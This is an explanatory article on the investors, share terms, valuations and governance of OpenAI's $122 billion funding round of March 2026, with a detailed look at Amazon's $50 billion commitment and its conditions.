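# Investors and structure of OpenAI's $122 billion funding round of March 2026

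## Background: OpenAI's shares and its earlier funding rounds

On 31 March 2026, OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, closed a funding round with $122 billion of committed capital, which is money that investors have agreed to provide but may not yet have paid. OpenAI (2026) reported a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money.

Amazon, the chip maker Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank had promised $110 billion of the $122 billion in February. Financial institutions, individuals and Microsoft supplied the rest. By comparison, Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX hoped to raise more than $75 billion in its stock market listing that summer (Ghaffary, 2026).

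### What the investors bought

The investors bought shares in OpenAI Group PBC, which had existed in that form for only five months. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to pay for its research. Investors in the subsidiary could earn profits only up to a cap, and anything above it belonged to the nonprofit.

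On 28 October 2025 OpenAI replaced this arrangement. The nonprofit was renamed the OpenAI Foundation, and the subsidiary became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company that must advance a stated public mission and weigh the interests of people other than its shareholders. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all owners now hold the same type of conventional stock, whose value rises in proportion to the company's. The restructuring also removed the profit caps, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* pointed out, so investors who bought shares in 2026 have no cap on their gains.

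Buying shares in OpenAI Group does not bring control of it, however. The Foundation owns the company's Class N common stock. In a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), whose office supervises charities in the state, OpenAI agreed that the Foundation's board alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors for as long as the Foundation holds this stock. The Foundation can also remove directors, and only its board can decide to give up the stock. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval before it sells the company, changes its mission, or creates any new shares that can vote for directors, other than Class B common stock, which it may issue in acquisitions. Investors who bought preferred shares in March 2026 would therefore have needed the Foundation's consent for those shares to carry a vote for directors.

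OpenAI also made commitments to Delaware, where it is incorporated. On safety and security issues, the directors of OpenAI Group may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). A committee of the Foundation's board can halt the release of a model.

Outside shareholders have one way to act against a director. Not For Private Gain, a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee, reviewed the company's certificate of incorporation. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains that a two-thirds vote of shareholders can also remove directors, although shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation would then choose the replacements. It held 26% of the shares after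 the reorganisation. If votes follow ownership and the Foundation opposes a removal, about 90% of the other shares would have to support it. Each issue of new shares reduces the Foundation's percentage and makes that threshold a little easier to reach.

A more serious doubt concerns the people who exercise the Foundation's powers, which include dismissing the board of OpenAI Group. When the reorganisation closed, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety committee, also sat on that board. OpenAI had promised that within a year a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board, but it had not named one by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). Not For Private Gain also asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers would survive an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares on a public exchange.

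### Preferred shares, tranches and valuations

Holders of preferred shares have rights ahead of holders of common shares, most often the right to be paid first if the company is sold or closes down.

In an invented example, a bakery's founder owns all 8 million of its common shares. The founder and investors agree that a share is worth $10, so the bakery's pre-money valuation, its value before any new money comes in, is $80 million. The investors commit $20 million and will receive 2 million new preferred shares in return. Adding the $20 million gives a post-money valuation of $100 million. The investors will own 20% of the bakery, and the founder's stake will fall from 100% to 80%, a reduction called dilution. The founder's stake will still be worth $80 million on paper, since it is 80% of $100 million.

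Now suppose the investors pay in two parts, or tranches, of $10 million each, and owe the second only if the bakery opens another shop. At signing, committed capital is $20 million and the founder can announce a value of $100 million, but the bakery has only $10 million in the bank. The investors hold 1 million of 9 million shares, or about 11%. If the other shop never opens, they stay at 11%, and at $10 a share the bakery is worth $90 million.

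Preferred shares protect investors if the company is sold for a low price. Suppose the bakery's investors hold preferred shares with a "1x liquidation preference", which lets them take back what they paid before the founder gets anything from a sale. If a rival buys the bakery for $50 million after both tranches have been paid, the investors can take their $20 million and leave the founder $30 million. With common shares they would have received 20% of the price, or $10 million. If the rival paid $200 million instead, the investors would do better to convert their preferred shares into common ones and collect $40 million. Preferred shares commonly convert automatically in an IPO, which ends the protection.

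SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) lists three tranches of $10 billion for its part of the OpenAI round, all at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion. SoftBank receives preferred shares that convert automatically to common shares on an IPO. It did not state a liquidation preference for these shares, whereas SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) gave a 1x preference for its 2025 investment.

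OpenAI's $852 billion valuation is the sum of its $730 billion pre-money valuation and the $122 billion investors committed. It therefore counts every committed dollar as if OpenAI already had it. On 31 March 2026, OpenAI had yet to receive much of that money. SoftBank's second and third tranches were due in July and October, and $35 billion of Amazon's money depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg, in *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026).

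### Earlier prices

Investors had put a price on OpenAI three times in the eighteen months before the round.

| Date | Transaction | Amount | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Funding round | $6.6 billion | $157 billion post-money |
| March 2025 | Funding round | up to $40 billion | $300 billion post-money |
| October 2025 | Employees' sale of existing shares | about $6.6 billion | $500 billion |

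OpenAI announced the two funding rounds in *New funding to scale the benefits of AI* (2024) and *New funding to build towards AGI* (2025). SoftBank led the 2025 round, and its contract made half of the $40 billion depend on OpenAI's reorganisation. SoftBank would pay $10 billion in April 2025 and up to $30 billion in December, but the December payment would fall to $10 billion if OpenAI had not by then changed how it divided profits among its owners. The contract allowed an extension into early 2026 in some circumstances, but OpenAI completed the change in October 2025. The round ended at $41 billion, including $11 billion from co-investors, TechInformed reported.

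The share sale of October 2025 raised no money for OpenAI and diluted nobody's percentage, because current and former employees were selling stock they already owned. The buyers included SoftBank, the investment firms Thrive Capital and Dragoneer, the Abu Dhabi fund MGX and the asset manager T. Rowe Price, all of which also invested in the round of March 2026. Ghaffary (2025), in *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk's SpaceX*, cautioned that the value attached to such a sale is separate from the valuation a company sets when it raises new money. OpenAI had allowed its staff to sell more than $10 billion of stock, and they sold about two thirds of that. A person close to the deal read this as a sign of the employees' confidence, which is possible, but that person may not be impartial.

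A post-money valuation includes the cash that investors have just added, so comparing $157 billion with $852 billion overstates the rise in OpenAI's value. Comparing each round's pre-money valuation with the price before it is fairer. On that basis, the company's value rose about 66% from October 2024 to March 2025, from $157 billion to $260 billion. It rose another 67% from the March round's post-money valuation of $300 billion to $500 billion in the employee sale, and then 46% to $730 billion in the 2026 round. These percentages are rough and are not the returns of any particular investor, because they ignore any shares that OpenAI issued in between and the reorganisation changed how the owners divided the company.

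### The owners before the round

OpenAI gives the ownership of OpenAI Group at the close of the reorganisation as follows:

- the OpenAI Foundation, 26%
- Microsoft, roughly 27%
- current and former employees and other investors, 47%

OpenAI valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion. In a joint statement, OpenAI and Microsoft valued Microsoft's at about $135 billion. Both figures imply that OpenAI as a whole was worth $500 billion, the valuation used in the employee share sale a few weeks earlier. The two companies calculated Microsoft's percentage on an "as-converted diluted basis", counting securities convertible into common shares as though their holders had already converted them. SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) gives SoftBank's stake as about 11% in December 2025, after SoftBank had paid the last of its 2025 commitment.

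The Foundation also holds a warrant, a contractual right to receive more shares if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years. The number of shares increases the further the price is above that mark. The warrant does not dilute any shareholder's stake until the shares are issued.

Critics dispute whether a 26% stake and a warrant were fair payment for the nonprofit's claim on all profits above the caps. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a sale at fair market value would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the shares, as Transformer reported. Not For Private Gain thought a full judgement impossible because OpenAI had disclosed neither the details of the old caps nor the full terms of the warrant. The exchange did give the Foundation a direct interest in the share price. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chairman of OpenAI's board,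 said that the Foundation would fund its philanthropy from this stake, beginning with a $25 billion commitment to health and to protection against the risks of AI.

### Why OpenAI needed the money

OpenAI had promised to buy far more computing than its sales could pay for. In March 2026 its revenue was $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year, and as of October 2025 it had yet to make a profit. In the reorganisation it contracted to buy a further $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, as Fortune (2025) reported. Chief executive Sam Altman put its total infrastructure commitments at roughly $1.4 trillion, according to a news article in the archive of Longterm Wiki. In February 2026 OpenAI told investors that it would spend about $600 billion on AI infrastructure by 2030, in Ghaffary's account. Spread evenly over the five years from 2026, that would be $120 billion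 a year, nearly as much as the entire round. Spending was likely to start lower and rise. PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, estimated committed computing costs at $15 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2027 and $80 billion in 2028, which adds up to slightly more than the round. PitchBook also put OpenAI's gross margin at 33%, so about two thirds of revenue went on delivering the service, before the cost of research. OpenAI itself projected that it would burn through $85 billion of cash in 2028 even if sales doubled that year, The Paypers reported in June 2026.

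## How the total rose from $110 billion to $122 billion

OpenAI announced the $110 billion from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank a month before it closed the round. The investors who joined in March added $12 billion, which raised the post-money valuation but left the pre-money valuation at $730 billion.

### From the first talks to the February announcement

News of the round came out in December 2025, two months after the employee share sale had valued OpenAI at $500 billion. On 17 December The Information published Muppidi and Roof's *OpenAI Has Discussed Raising Tens of Billions at Valuation Around $750 Billion*, which drew on three people with knowledge of the discussions. The talks were preliminary, and OpenAI declined to comment. Amazon eventually promised $50 billion, but that month it was in early talks with OpenAI about investing $10 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Mulls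 Funding at $750 Billion Value, Information Says* (2025).

Within days, the Wall Street Journal reported higher figures, saying that OpenAI wanted to raise up to $100 billion at a valuation of up to $830 billion and hoped to finish by the end of March at the earliest (summarised in TechBriefly, 2025). On 21 January 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Meets Mideast Investors for $50 Billion Round* (2026) put the sum at $50 billion or more and the valuation between about $750 billion and $830 billion. Altman had recently met investors in the Middle East, including state-backed funds in Abu Dhabi. The two reports are compatible, since $50 billion was a minimum and $100 billion a maximum, but they make it hard to identify one original target. Claw Times, a small news site, made the plan sound firmer than it was when it later wrote that the round had well exceeded an "initial target of $100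 billion".

By 19 February the plan had two phases, according to Ghaffary, Sisco and colleagues in *OpenAI funding on track to top US$100 bil in latest round*. Strategic investors, which are companies with business as well as financial reasons to invest, would commit first. Amazon was likely to invest up to $50 billion and SoftBank up to $30 billion, and Nvidia had discussed $20 billion, for a total of up to $100 billion. Microsoft was also due to take part in this phase, but the report gave no amount. Venture capital firms, sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds) and other financial investors would follow.

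OpenAI announced the result of the first phase on 27 February in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). Amazon had committed $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion. Nvidia's commitment was $10 billion larger than the previous week's figure, which accounts for the whole difference between $100 billion and $110 billion. Microsoft was not among the investors listed. OpenAI said it expected more financial investors to join as the round progressed.

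After this announcement, Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI had "closed" a $110 billion round, although the round stayed open for another month. IFR's *OpenAI secures US$110bn as Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank go all-in* (2026) more accurately called the money "cornerstone commitments". Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank were the anchor investors, whose large early commitments made up the core of the round.

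### The additions in March

On 24 March Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, discussed the round with Jim Cramer on CNBC. According to CFO Dive's report on the interview, OpenAI was on track to raise $120 billion, up from $110 billion in February. Claw Times quoted Friar as saying "north of $120 billion". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026) reported the same day that OpenAI would close the round the following week. The round closed on 31 March at $122 billion.

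OpenAI had planned a second phase all along, so the growth from $110 billion to $122 billion is weak evidence of unexpected demand, though Cramer called the round "the most successful fundraising round in history". In February, some of the people who spoke to Ghaffary and colleagues thought the valuation including the new money could exceed $850 billion. Subtracting the pre-money valuation of $730 billion gives a round of more than $120 billion, so they had roughly foreseen the final size five weeks before Friar's interview.

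They may not have foreseen who would provide the money. If the strategic investors had put in close to $100 billion, as the February report suggested, the second phase would have needed to raise more than $20 billion to reach that valuation. It raised $12 billion, and part of that came from Microsoft, which had been due to invest in the first phase. OpenAI may therefore have relied more on Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, and less on financial investors, than it had intended. This is only an inference from figures from different anonymous sources, none of whom named a target for the second phase.

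### Why the valuation went from $840 billion to $852 billion

The two announcements imply different post-money valuations:

- in February, $730 billion + $110 billion = $840 billion
- in March, $730 billion + $122 billion = $852 billion

When later investors pay the same price per share as earlier ones, the pre-money valuation does not change, and the post-money valuation rises by one dollar for each dollar they commit. The extra $12 billion in the March figure is the later investors' money and did not make the existing shares more valuable.

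The additional $12 billion slightly reduced the earlier investors' percentages. An investment of $30 billion is 3.57% of $840 billion and 3.52% of $852 billion. The stake is worth $30 billion on paper in both cases, because the new money raised the company's valuation enough to offset the investor's smaller share.

OpenAI gave only the post-money figure, $852 billion, when it closed the round. Subtracting the $122 billion raised leaves a pre-money valuation of $730 billion, which is the basis for the claim that the price stayed the same. SoftBank's terms support that claim because they use the same $730 billion for all three of its tranches.

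Journalists published at least five valuations between December and March, most of which fit together once the new money is separated out.

| Valuation | Date | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| $750 billion | December 2025 | Early talks; unclear whether it included new money |
| $830 billion | December 2025 to February 2026 | $730 billion plus the $100 billion then under discussion |
| $730 billion | 27 February 2026 | OpenAI before any new money |
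| $840 billion | 27 February 2026 | $730 billion plus the $110 billion from the anchor investors |
| $852 billion | 31 March 2026 | $730 billion plus the final $122 billion |

Ghaffary and colleagues described the $830 billion as the earlier expectation for the company's value, including the new funding. The January range of $750 billion to $830 billion is harder to explain. A $50 billion round on top of $730 billion would have produced $780 billion, which is within the range, but investors may still have been negotiating the pre-money price then.

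Reports can confuse readers when they don't specify whether a valuation is pre-money or post-money. RTÉ's *OpenAI raises $110 billion in record funding round* said that the February deal valued OpenAI at $730 billion, without the word "pre-money", whereas Tom's Hardware gave both $730 billion and $840 billion. Someone who read $730 billion in February and $852 billion in March could easily conclude that OpenAI had become $122 billion more valuable in a month, although its pre-money valuation had not changed.

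Counting the new investment in the valuation also inflates the growth rate. TechBriefly described $830 billion as a 66% jump from the valuation in the employee share sale, but without the new investors' $100 billion, the rise is 46%.

### Who supplied the added $12 billion

OpenAI said it had raised over $3 billion from individuals, who bought through banks. The Next Web (2026) and Capital Brief's *OpenAI raises record USD122b with USD3b from individual investors via banks* both explained that this money was part of the added $12 billion. Institutions and Microsoft must then have supplied the rest, a little under $9 billion.

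This subtraction is correct only if the anchor investors did not increase their commitments in March. Bloomberg reported the same amounts for all three companies after the close as OpenAI had announced in February. So although OpenAI said that SoftBank "co-led the round" with five investment firms, SoftBank does not appear to have added to the $30 billion already counted in the $110 billion.

The figures are also rounded. A total of $122 billion could mean anything from $121.5 billion to $122.5 billion, so the March investors may have added between $11.5 billion and $12.5 billion. Institutions and Microsoft supplied between $8 billion and $9.5 billion of that, depending on how far above $3 billion the individuals' share was. Wealth Professional's *OpenAI’s mega raise tests how much AI hype money can buy*, citing CNBC, noted that Microsoft's amount was undisclosed, so the split between Microsoft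 and the institutions is unknown.

Accounts of the round often also include $10 billion from venture capital. This figure dates from 24 March, when Bloomberg Law reported that OpenAI was close to raising "about $10 billion from venture investors". If the figure were exact, adding it and the $3 billion from individuals to the $110 billion would give $123 billion, which is $1 billion more than the round's total.

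Rounding could explain the gap. If the institutions and Microsoft had committed around $9 billion, a person close to the deal might well have called it "about $10 billion". The $3 billion from individuals would then have been separate, bringing the total to $122 billion ($110 billion + $9 billion + $3 billion).

Alternatively, the $10 billion may have been an early count of everything OpenAI had secured beyond the first $110 billion, including some or all of the individuals' money. In that case, up to $2 billion more arrived in the last week. Friar's remarks are consistent with this, since Friar was describing how much the whole round had grown. An offer that brought in over $3 billion by 31 March had probably attracted some buyers by 24 March.

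Rounding seems the more likely explanation. Bloomberg attributed the $10 billion to investment firms, and all the new investors CFO Dive listed from the interview were institutions. The difference between the two explanations is small, and only a breakdown from OpenAI by type of investor and date could show which is right. The $10 billion and the $3 billion are certainly not both exact and separate amounts.

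"Venture capital" is a loose name for this group. A venture capital firm collects money from outside investors and uses it to buy stakes in young private companies. Andreessen Horowitz, one of the firms that led the March phase, does this. T. Rowe Price, which also led it, mainly manages mutual funds, while TPG is a private equity firm and MGX invests for Abu Dhabi. According to Claw Times, Friar mentioned venture capital firms, private equity, mutual funds and sovereign entities in the CNBC interview. The Decoder's *OpenAI expands its record funding round to over $120 billion* also mentioned Microsoft, a software company that already owned about a quarter of OpenAI, as a participant in the $10 billion expansion. OpenAI's February term, "financial investors", fits everyone in the group except Microsoft. Strictly defined, venture capital firms must have supplied well under $10 billion.

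### The $4.7 billion credit facility

When it closed the round, OpenAI also announced that it had expanded its revolving credit facility to about $4.7 billion, which lets it borrow, repay and borrow again up to that limit. The lenders include JPMorgan Chase, Citi, Goldman Sachs and HSBC. OpenAI had not borrowed any of the money at the time.

The $4.7 billion facility is not part of the $122 billion because it is debt. OpenAI must repay whatever it borrows from the banks, which receive no shares. The investors in the round do receive shares, and OpenAI does not have to return their money by a fixed date. The valuation also shows that OpenAI did not count the facility as new investment, since that would have raised the post-money figure to about $857 billion.

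The stronger reason for leaving the facility out of the $122 billion is that the banks promised to lend to OpenAI, whereas the investors promised to buy part of it. OpenAI had also not yet drawn on the facility, but that is a weaker reason because much of the $122 billion had not arrived by 31 March either.

The $4.7 billion facility could help OpenAI pay its bills between instalments from investors. OpenAI lost $8 billion in 2025, according to IFR, and at that rate the full facility would cover about seven months of losses. IFR reported that losses over the following four years could exceed $200 billion, more than the facility and the whole round combined.

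### Whether it is still the largest private round

OpenAI also set the previous record, with a 2025 round of just over $40 billion that overtook the $14 billion the Chinese payments company Ant Group raised in 2018, according to Sharecast News (2026). OpenAI's competitor Anthropic took second place in February 2026 with $30 billion. OpenAI's $122 billion round was about three times the old record.

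No later private round appears to have raised nearly as much. The largest was Anthropic's in May 2026, which raised $65 billion, a little over half of OpenAI's total. Anthropic (2026) announced a post-money valuation of $965 billion, so within two months investors had valued Anthropic more highly than OpenAI. The big rounds that summer were far smaller. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek raised 50 billion yuan, or roughly $7 billion, according to AlleyWatch's *The 19 Largest Global Startup Funding Rounds of June 2026* (2026), and the largest round in AlleyWatch's *The 19 Largest Global Startup Funding Rounds of July 2026* (2026) was $2.8 billion.

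OpenAI's record total includes money that may never arrive, and much of its lead over Anthropic's $65 billion comes from counting commitments instead of cash. Without Amazon's conditional $35 billion, the round comes to $87 billion, which is still well ahead. Also leaving out the $20 billion that SoftBank was to pay in July and October brings it down to $67 billion, barely more than Anthropic's total. This comparison is harsh on OpenAI, because it makes no similar deductions from Anthropic's total and SoftBank's later payments depended mainly on the date.

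The March round was not OpenAI's last private round before an IPO, although The Decoder thought at the time that it could be. By early November, OpenAI had reportedly raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). That is less than a tenth of the record $122 billion raised in March.

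## Amazon's $50 billion commitment and its conditions

Amazon promised OpenAI $50 billion in two contracts signed on 27 February 2026. This was about 41% of the round and more than any other investor promised. Amazon disclosed the terms in its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a notice that US-listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) after important events. One contract required Amazon to buy $15 billion of Series C Preferred Stock, the class of OpenAI preferred shares sold in this round, on 31 March. The other, an equity commitment letter, required it to buy a further $35 billion of shares later if stated events occurred.

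Amazon paid the $15 billion by the due date. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter that ended on 31 March lists the investment, and the cash flow statement includes a matching outflow of $15.4 billion for acquisitions, private investments and similar items.

Amazon's operations brought in $26.0 billion that quarter, but it spent $44.2 billion on property and equipment, about $18 billion more than it brought in, before it invested anything in OpenAI. It raised $53.4 billion of long-term debt and ended the quarter with $143 billion in cash and marketable securities, $20 billion more than at the start. Nobody can match the OpenAI payment to a particular bond, but without borrowing Amazon's reserves would have shrunk. Those reserves were about four times the $35 billion it had yet to pay OpenAI, so there was little doubt that Amazon could afford the rest.

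### The price per share

Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), the text of the letter, gives no figure for the "Per-Share Purchase Price". It does state that Amazon committed exactly $34,999,999,447.98 for 50,895,254 shares, which works out to $687.6869 per share.

The commitment is $552.02 short of $35 billion because the letter does not allow fractional shares. After buying 50,895,254 shares, Amazon would have had too little left to buy another. GeekWire noticed the shortfall when Amazon published the letter.

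The price can be checked against the $15 billion purchase, which the letter lists as 21,812,252 shares. At $687.6869 each, they cost $14,999,999,959.90. The remaining $40.10 is again less than the price of one share. Amazon therefore agreed to pay the same price for both parts of its investment, however long it took to buy the rest.

The fixed price of $687.69 a share would benefit Amazon if OpenAI's shares became more valuable, but Amazon would have to pay it even if OpenAI went public at a lower price. One clause reduced that risk. If OpenAI later sold shares so cheaply that it had to give other Series C holders a better rate of conversion into common shares, Amazon would get the same improvement on shares it had not yet bought.

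### How Amazon could come to buy the shares

Amazon could buy the remaining shares by choice, and two events could force it to buy them.

| What starts the purchase | How much Amazon buys | When |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon decides to buy | Any or all of the remaining shares | Sixth business day after it notifies OpenAI |
| OpenAI meets undisclosed milestones | All the remaining shares | Five business days after OpenAI's notice arrives |
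| OpenAI prepares to list its shares in the US | All the remaining shares | Four weeks after OpenAI's notice, or five business days after it publicly files for the listing, whichever is later |

Amazon could start a voluntary purchase by email. OpenAI could ordinarily delay the purchase by up to 20 further business days, but only for reasonable regulatory reasons.

If OpenAI signed an agreement to sell itself, Amazon no longer had to invest, but it could still choose to until shortly before the sale closed. OpenAI had to give it at least seven business days' notice. Amazon could therefore have invested only if the buyer was paying a high price.

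To go public in the United States, a company files a registration statement, Form S-1, which describes its business and finances. It can first submit the form confidentially for SEC review and publish it later. OpenAI had to notify Amazon after the confidential filing and at least six weeks before the expected listing. Amazon's payment could not fall due until five business days after the public filing.

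Suppose OpenAI notifies Amazon on 1 February 2027 and files publicly on 8 March. Four weeks from the notice is 1 March and five business days from the public filing is 15 March, so Amazon pays on the later date, 15 March. If OpenAI instead files publicly on 8 February, the four weeks end later and Amazon pays on 1 March. If OpenAI files confidentially and never publishes the form, Amazon owes nothing.

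Amazon would therefore normally pay before trading began. The 8-K summary is less precise, describing the duty as arising when OpenAI completes an IPO or a direct listing. The difference matters to OpenAI because the earlier payment would give it the $35 billion before it sold shares to the public.

If something such as a late regulatory approval delayed the purchase until after the listing, Amazon would receive publicly traded common stock instead of Series C preferred stock. It would get the shares its preferred stock would have converted into, at the same effective price.

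### Conditions, guarantee and end date

Even after one of the two events, Amazon had to pay only if OpenAI met the closing conditions or Amazon waived them. The purchase had to have any regulatory approvals it needed. OpenAI could not be in bankruptcy or under contract to be sold, and its chief executive or chief financial officer had to certify that OpenAI's main statements about itself were still true.

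Amazon withheld the wording of two other conditions, headed "Specified Event(s)" and "Commercial Agreements". Other clauses give some idea of what a Specified Event is. OpenAI had to tell Amazon within two business days of its senior managers learning that one had begun or ended. If one began before a listing and was still going on a year after the listing, the rest of Amazon's commitment would lapse. These terms would fit a lawsuit or a government investigation, but also other kinds of event.

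The buyer named in the letter is a subsidiary, Amazon.com NV Investment Holdings LLC. A subsidiary may own very little, and its parent does not normally have to pay its debts, so OpenAI obtained a guarantee from the parent, Amazon.com, Inc., which promised to pay if the subsidiary did not, even if the subsidiary went bankrupt. OpenAI could demand the money from the parent without first trying to collect it from the subsidiary.

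Either company could ask a Delaware court to order the other to complete a purchase. They capped damages at the part of the $35 billion that Amazon had not yet paid, except for fraud or wilful misconduct.

If Amazon had not invested the full amount by 31 December 2028, its obligation to buy and OpenAI's obligation to sell would end. They would end sooner if either company validly terminated the joint collaboration agreement, one of the commercial contracts the two signed on the same day.

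### What the milestone may have been

Under the letter, a "Mandatory Funding Event" would force an immediate purchase, but Amazon blacked out the term's definition. Its 8-K mentioned only "specified milestones", so the public documents don't show what the event is.

In February The Information reported that Amazon's conditions could include OpenAI going public or achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. The Verge and others also speculated that the hidden milestones involved AGI. GeekWire thought Altman had signalled otherwise when he told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached."

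Altman's remark does not rule out an AGI milestone, because he was talking about contracts that end when OpenAI reaches AGI, as parts of its contract with Microsoft could. An AGI milestone would instead require Amazon to pay $35 billion at that point.

Amazon's own timetable is a better reason for doubt. In February it announced that the $35 billion would follow within months, "when certain conditions are met". Amazon expected to pay soon, so it was probably not relying on AGI alone, although it may have had an IPO in mind. The contract would also have needed a test that both companies could apply, since Amazon had only five business days to pay. AGI has no agreed definition, so any AGI clause must have used something more specific, such as a benchmark result or a financial target. The milestone may well have had some connection with AGI, but the only public evidence for that is one report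 based on unnamed sources.

### The agreements on chips and cloud services

Amazon also wanted OpenAI as a customer. On the day of the investment, affiliates of the two companies signed a cloud computing contract and the joint collaboration agreement, which covers products.

In November 2025, OpenAI had signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, for access to hundreds of thousands of Nvidia processors, as RTÉ's *OpenAI, Amazon strike $38 billion deal for ChatGPT maker to use AWS* reported. The February contract added $100 billion over eight years and moved the emphasis to Amazon's own hardware. OpenAI promised to use about 2 gigawatts of computing capacity, roughly the output of two large nuclear power stations, based on Trainium, a chip that Amazon designed as a cheaper alternative to Nvidia's. In a joint release carried by Business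 Wire, the companies specified the Trainium3 chip and its successor, Trainium4, with the first Trainium4 deliveries expected in 2027. Amazon reported with its first-quarter results that OpenAI's use of this capacity also begins to build up in 2027.

Axios' *Amazon deal with OpenAI shakes up AI landscape* (2026) put OpenAI's total commitment at $138 billion over eight years, combining the old and new contracts. Spread evenly over their terms, the two contracts would cost OpenAI about $18 billion a year while both were running, or three quarters of its annual revenue at the March 2026 rate. Actual spending is likely to start lower because the Trainium capacity arrives later. The additional $100 billion is twice what Amazon invested, and critics cite deals like this in the argument about suppliers that fund their own customers.

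The $100 billion was not guaranteed either. Amazon disclosed in its quarterly report that the enlarged contract includes obligations about the performance of AWS's chips. It also cautioned that the timing and amount of revenue from its long-term contracts depend on how much customers use and on whether Amazon meets its own obligations. If Trainium4 arrived late or worked badly, OpenAI might have grounds to spend less, but neither company has published the terms.

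According to Amazon, the product agreement made AWS the only outside cloud provider allowed to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses to build and manage AI agents. OpenAI also agreed to develop customised models for Amazon's consumer applications, and the two companies planned a "Stateful Runtime Environment" on Bedrock, the AWS service through which businesses use AI models.

The word "stateful" helped separate Amazon's rights from Microsoft's. In a stateless service, the connection closes after a program sends a request to a model and receives an answer. A stateful service keeps a record of earlier work, which an agent needs for tasks with many steps. GeekWire explained that Microsoft's Azure remained the exclusive cloud provider for OpenAI's stateless programming interfaces, and that Frontier itself still ran on Azure even when AWS sold it. OpenAI could not have made these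 arrangements much earlier, because until October 2025 Microsoft had the right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, and OpenAI could not develop products jointly with other companies.

The equity commitment letter tied Amazon's investment to this partnership. If the joint collaboration agreement had ended, Amazon's duty to provide the rest of the $35 billion would have ended too. The redacted "Commercial Agreements" condition suggests a further connection. The letter also has a redacted definition of "Material Breach", so the condition may have released Amazon if OpenAI broke one of the contracts. The public text does not show whether OpenAI could have cut its spending on AWS if Amazon had failed to invest.

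Amazon made a similar arrangement with Anthropic a few weeks later and disclosed more about it. Its quarterly report describes a financing facility of up to $20 billion that Anthropic can draw on in stages as Amazon delivers computing capacity. Amazon may have tied OpenAI's $35 billion to similar milestones, but nothing in the published letter confirms it.

### When Amazon paid the $35 billion

Amazon completed the investment in July 2026. According to its second-quarter report, filed on 31 July, it paid $13.7 billion of the $35 billion between April and June and the remaining $21.3 billion after 30 June. PYMNTS and the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体 (*亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*) both reported these amounts from the filing. With the $15 billion from March, the payments total $50 billion.

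The Financial Times reported on 1 August that OpenAI had received the last of Amazon's $50 billion that week. According to 张's Chinese summary of the article, *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, neither an IPO nor the technological milestone had occurred, which would mean that Amazon chose to pay before either condition was met.

The contract supports this account. Either the milestones or a listing would have obliged Amazon to buy all the remaining shares at once, whereas it could voluntarily buy any number. Amazon bought $13.7 billion of stock in one quarter and the rest in the next, which suggests the purchase was voluntary. However, the letter allowed a forced purchase to proceed in parts if the law temporarily prevented Amazon from buying some of the shares, so the split alone does not prove that the purchase was voluntary.

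OpenAI's reported confidential IPO filing in June could not have forced Amazon to pay either. It would have allowed OpenAI to send Amazon a listing notice, but Amazon would have had to pay only after a public filing. The confidential filing may still have influenced Amazon, because it had less to gain by waiting if it expected to have to pay within months.

The Information noted that Amazon gave no reason for paying early. Under the letter, Amazon could have kept its $35 billion and still had the right to buy shares at $687.69 each until OpenAI went public or the contract ended. By paying early, it gave up the use of the money and the chance that the obligation would lapse, so it probably had a reason beyond the share price.

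The most specific explanation, which 张 attributes to people who spoke to the Financial Times, is that Amazon agreed to put in the full amount only after OpenAI renegotiated its cloud contract with Microsoft in April. Microsoft had considered legal action because OpenAI's deal with Amazon might have broken that contract. Publicly, however, Microsoft and OpenAI had said in a joint statement in February that their agreements had always allowed for partnerships like the one with Amazon. The April changes ended Microsoft's near-exclusive hold on OpenAI's cloud services and opened them to AWS.

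This explanation fits the dates, since Amazon made no payment towards the $35 billion until the second quarter. Amazon also had good reason to wait until the dispute was over. A successful legal challenge from Microsoft could have stopped it from selling the OpenAI products it had bargained for, and might have led to the end of the joint collaboration agreement, which would have cancelled the rest of the commitment. But Amazon had already signed the letter in February, so after April it can only have "agreed" to pay without waiting for the milestones or a listing.

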